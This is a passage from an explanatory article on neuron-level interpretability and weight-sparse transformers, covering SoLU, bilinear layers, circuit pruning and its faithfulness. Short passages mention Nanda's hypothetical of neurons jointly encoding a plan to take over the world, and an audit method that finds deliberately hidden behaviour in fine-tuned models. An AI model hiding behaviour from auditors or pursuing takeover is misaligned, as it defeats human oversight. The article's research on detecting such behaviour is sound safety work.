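The router may also make neurons look cleaner than they are. If it sent only French text to one expert, every neuron there would seem to specialise in French, even if it would also respond to other text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai ignored the router and grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items. The neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router's groups, so much of the selectivity in those models came from sorting the tokens. The model Goodfire used may be different,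 because its router depends much less on which token it receives, but nobody has yet run this check on it.

These results need confirmation. They come from an author's first post on the forum LessWrong, dated 28 November 2026, and no one has reviewed them. The post tests only how many neurons a model needs. The author has yet to publish a study of whether 90% of poles have one main job.

### From readable neurons to a readable model

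Enthusiasm for the essay went well beyond what its evidence supports. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Mowshowitz thinks the work is a solid contribution but overstated in places, and he doesn't think it means anyone is about to solve interpretability.

Some researchers were harsher. Christopher Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Both spoke before the November papers appeared. Potts's criticism is weaker now that there are measurements,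 though most of these still need independent replication.

Hilton's figure doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90%, because describing a neuron is much easier than explaining what a network does with it. In the XOR network, changing the −2 weight to −1 leaves the descriptions of both hidden neurons correct, but the network no longer computes XOR. A language model has an enormous number of such weights. Descriptions of its MLP neurons also leave out the attention heads.

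Nanda has a similar concern about safety. He thinks people may understand part of what a neuron does but will struggle to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Accurate descriptions of the two neurons would not reveal the plan. He calls the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question and that some people have taken his claims too far.

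Older work on images supports the concern about completeness. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Explanations based on principal components were more complete and easier for people to understand. But AlexNet dates from 2012, and Cammarata's retraining experiment suggests that older designs have messier neurons, so the result may differ in a modern network.

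Neurons can be useful before anyone understands a whole model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activated them and what they added to the output, with no further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to a model's activations changed its behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

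Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find deliberately hidden behaviour. They applied this comparison to models trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it.

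## Can a network be trained so that its connections are readable?

Most of the methods described so far try to interpret a network after it has been trained. The alternative is to change the design or the training so that the network is easier to interpret. Cammarata's new version of InceptionV1 had more readable neurons, although its improvements were meant to help deep layers learn. Other researchers have aimed specifically for readability, and the most drastic method forces nearly all the weights to be zero.

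### Making neurons compete

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt. It replaced the usual function in a transformer's MLP layers with one that makes the neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of totals for all the neurons in a layer. A single active neuron keeps most of its value, so (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A pattern spread over four neurons shrinks from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). This creates an incentive during training to give a feature its own neuron.

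In a blind comparison, people could quickly find a clear explanation for 60% of the neurons, up from 35% in ordinary models. The gain was smaller in the largest models.

On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. An extra layer normalisation step removed this penalty, but may also have brought back superposition. The step subtracts the average and rescales the result to a standard size. For example, SoLU shrinks (1, −1, 1, −1) to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), and normalisation turns this back into (1, −1, 1, −1). Later layers can then still use features spread over many neurons, even though those features are faint in the activations before normalisation, which the researchers examined. Elhage and colleagues thought the change was worthwhile, but warned that it might make some features readable by hiding others.

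### Bilinear layers

A bilinear neuron is a gated neuron without Swish, the variant that did nearly as well as SwiGLU in Shazeer's tests. It multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, so its activation is a sum over pairs of inputs, with a fixed weight for each pair. For the bilinear neuron that computes XOR, this gives

(x₁ − x₂) × (x₁ − x₂) = x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁x₂

With inputs of 0 or 1, each active input adds 1, and having both active subtracts 2. Summing the pair weights of all the neurons gives one table per output, and these tables describe the layer exactly for every input. A ReLU layer has no such tables, because the effect of its weights depends on which neurons are active.

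In 2024 Michael Pearce and colleagues split such tables into independent patterns and found that a few patterns often captured much of what a layer did. They used the weights alone to construct images that fooled a classifier. An exact description of a language model's layer can still be hard to read because the numbers in its residual stream, unlike pixels, have no obvious meanings. With a stream of 2,048 numbers, each table also has about 4.2 million entries.

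### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and allowed only a small share of the weights to be nonzero. In the sparsest models, the share was about one in 1,000.

After every AdamW update, the program keeps the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix may keep two of its four weights and an update produces 0.6, −0.4, 0.1 and −0.05, the program changes them to 0.6, −0.4, 0 and 0. The zeroed weights still receive gradients, so a later update can make one large enough to be kept. The program keeps every weight at the start of training and usually reduces the number gradually over the first half of the run.

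A neuron with only a few connections can't spread a concept over many numbers in the stream. The zero weights also make those numbers more likely to have individual meanings. Rotating the coordinates of an ordinary transformer's stream has no effect on its outputs, but here it would make most of the zero weights nonzero. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao adds the advantage that the connections are certain to be sparse, with no interference weights.

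### Isolating a circuit

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they used a program to find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 on the task, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the correct token. The program learned which parts of the model could be deleted and fixed each deleted part at its average activation.

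An ordinary, or dense, model has almost no zero weights. Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Deleting only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task, so the model depended on the circuit.

In a model of a given size, allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and easier to read but made the predictions worse. Widening the model without allowing more nonzero weights improved both readability and predictions, because training could choose from more possible connections.

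### How the model closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for this task has nine connections:

1. The embedding of the opening mark uses one number in the stream for double marks and another for single marks.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these numbers and write to two others. One of these is positive for either kind of mark. The other records the type, and is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
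3. In layer 10, an attention head uses the number that detects any mark as its key and the number that records the type as its value.
4. The head's query at the last token is positive and nearly constant, so the head attends to the position with a high key, which is that of the opening mark. It copies the type from there to the last position.
5. A positive result favours a closing double mark, and a negative one favours a single mark.

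If the opening mark gets an attention score of 6 and ten other tokens each get 0, the head gives the mark 97.6% of its attention. A type of +1 then arrives as about +0.98, and a type of −1 as about −0.98.

The two neurons and the attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could have found this circuit without knowing the task. The number that the head writes to also keeps its meaning across ordinary training text, where it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. However, the researchers say they picked an especially clear example.

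### Using a circuit to predict mistakes

Another task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a later head turns the average into a yes or no.

This method should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The complete model made this mistake, closing long nested lists with too few brackets. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made the model close a simple list with two brackets instead of one. Successful predictions like these are better evidence for an explanation than a circuit's small size is, because the program that found the circuit hadn't used these cases.

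The bracket circuit is much harder to trace than the quotation circuit. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts that the short description leaves out have another 1,217. The researchers studied only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

### Small circuits can mislead

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on short stories. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of his three tasks. On the third, the advantage was smaller and appeared in only some of the models.

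He then used the pruning program to search for a circuit that the model had no reason to contain, one that predicts "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The pruned model was more than 95% accurate with about 30 nodes (neurons, attention channels and places where a layer reads or writes the stream). A sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. A small circuit can therefore be partly a product of the search.

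Pruning also changed how the model solved a real task, which was to continue sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the right pronoun, in this case "him". If every example pairs a man with a woman, a circuit can find the answer from Leo's gender or by choosing the opposite of Mia's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it couldn't have relied only on the second person's gender. Many of the pruned circuits did rely only on that, and they failed on almost all of the same-gender sentences.

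Drori set deleted parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues held them at their average. Setting them to zero usually gives smaller circuits. Drori suspects that using averages would have been more faithful to the model, but a circuit for "he" and "she" would then need about 100 nodes. He blames the pruning and says his results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising.

### Testing one weight at a time

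Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters across all the kinds of text the model was trained on. They did not prune the model for a particular task.

They set one MLP weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read these passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". For a rule to count as good, keeping the weight only where the rule is true must undo at least 75% of the damage from removing the weight, keeping it only where the rule is false must undo no more than 25%, and the rule must be true at no more than half of all positions.

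For example, suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. Keeping it only where the rule is true cuts the increase to 0.0002, an 80% reduction, while keeping it only where the rule is false cuts the increase to 0.0009, a 10% reduction, so the rule passes.

The strictest version of the test repeated this on ten new samples of text and required a reliably high average:

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
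|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are shares of the sampled nonzero weights. The two models trained on short stories, both from Drori, make the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training data. About a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss passed in the sparse models.

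Most nonzero weights still failed, but the rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight that depends on the meaning of a whole sentence would fail even if it had a clear purpose. Changing which language model wrote the rules also changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points on an easier version of the test, though the order of the four models stayed the same. The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it does.

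The results can add detail to a neuron's description. For example, one neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these weights matter mainly for one-digit numbers, others for two-digit or three-digit numbers.

### Cost and size

Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability. AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the circuits built for such blocks, but only about 60 trillion in the more flexible circuits that suit a sparse model's scattered weights. Better software could narrow the gap, but the researchers don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They hope to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language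 model.

They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge in November 2026. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports on models that have about 416 million parameters, with 25% to 90% of their weights at zero, and were trained on computer-checked mathematical proofs. Even the sparsest of these keeps about 42 million nonzero weights, or one in ten, compared with one in 1,000 for the sparsest Python models.

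### From sparse models to dense ones

If the most capable models remain dense, sparse ones are useful mainly for what they reveal about dense ones. Some evidence suggests that the two behave alike. Sparse and dense models predict largely the same tokens poorly, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. But networks can give the same answers through different mechanisms, so similar mistakes don't prove that the circuits match.

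Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one by training the sparse model together with bridges, small networks that translate activations between the two. In a four-layer sparse model, they changed the activation that recorded the type of quotation mark from its value for a double mark to its value for a single mark, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results show that the dense model uses corresponding information, but its weights could still process it differently from the sparse model's.

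*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with an existing dense model and rewrites its weights. It replaces each matrix W with a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. For example, if four inputs connect to four outputs and all 16 weights are 1, a single unit in between can add up the inputs and pass the sum to every output. This produces the same outputs with eight connections.

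When they replaced one matrix at a time, in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, circuits needed fewer connections than with transcoders of equal accuracy. Fitting the new matrices took less than 1% as much data. They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. Small errors can accumulate when many matrices change at once, but they report that the method still worked after they fine-tuned the nonzero values. However, many of the new units read from or write to individual numbers in a dense model's stream, which have no fixed meaning, so a circuit with few connections may still be hard to interpret.

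Further training can also make only part of a finished model sparse. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) trained attention heads to use fewer connections between positions, and found circuits with up to 100 times fewer connections between components.

Deleting weights after training seems to help less. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tried this on image classifiers and found that the remaining weights fell into more distinct groups, but the circuits for individual image classes were no simpler. The paper suggests, but has not yet tested, that a network can organise its computation around sparse connections if they are sparse during training, whereas later deletion only removes pieces of a computation that formed in a dense network.
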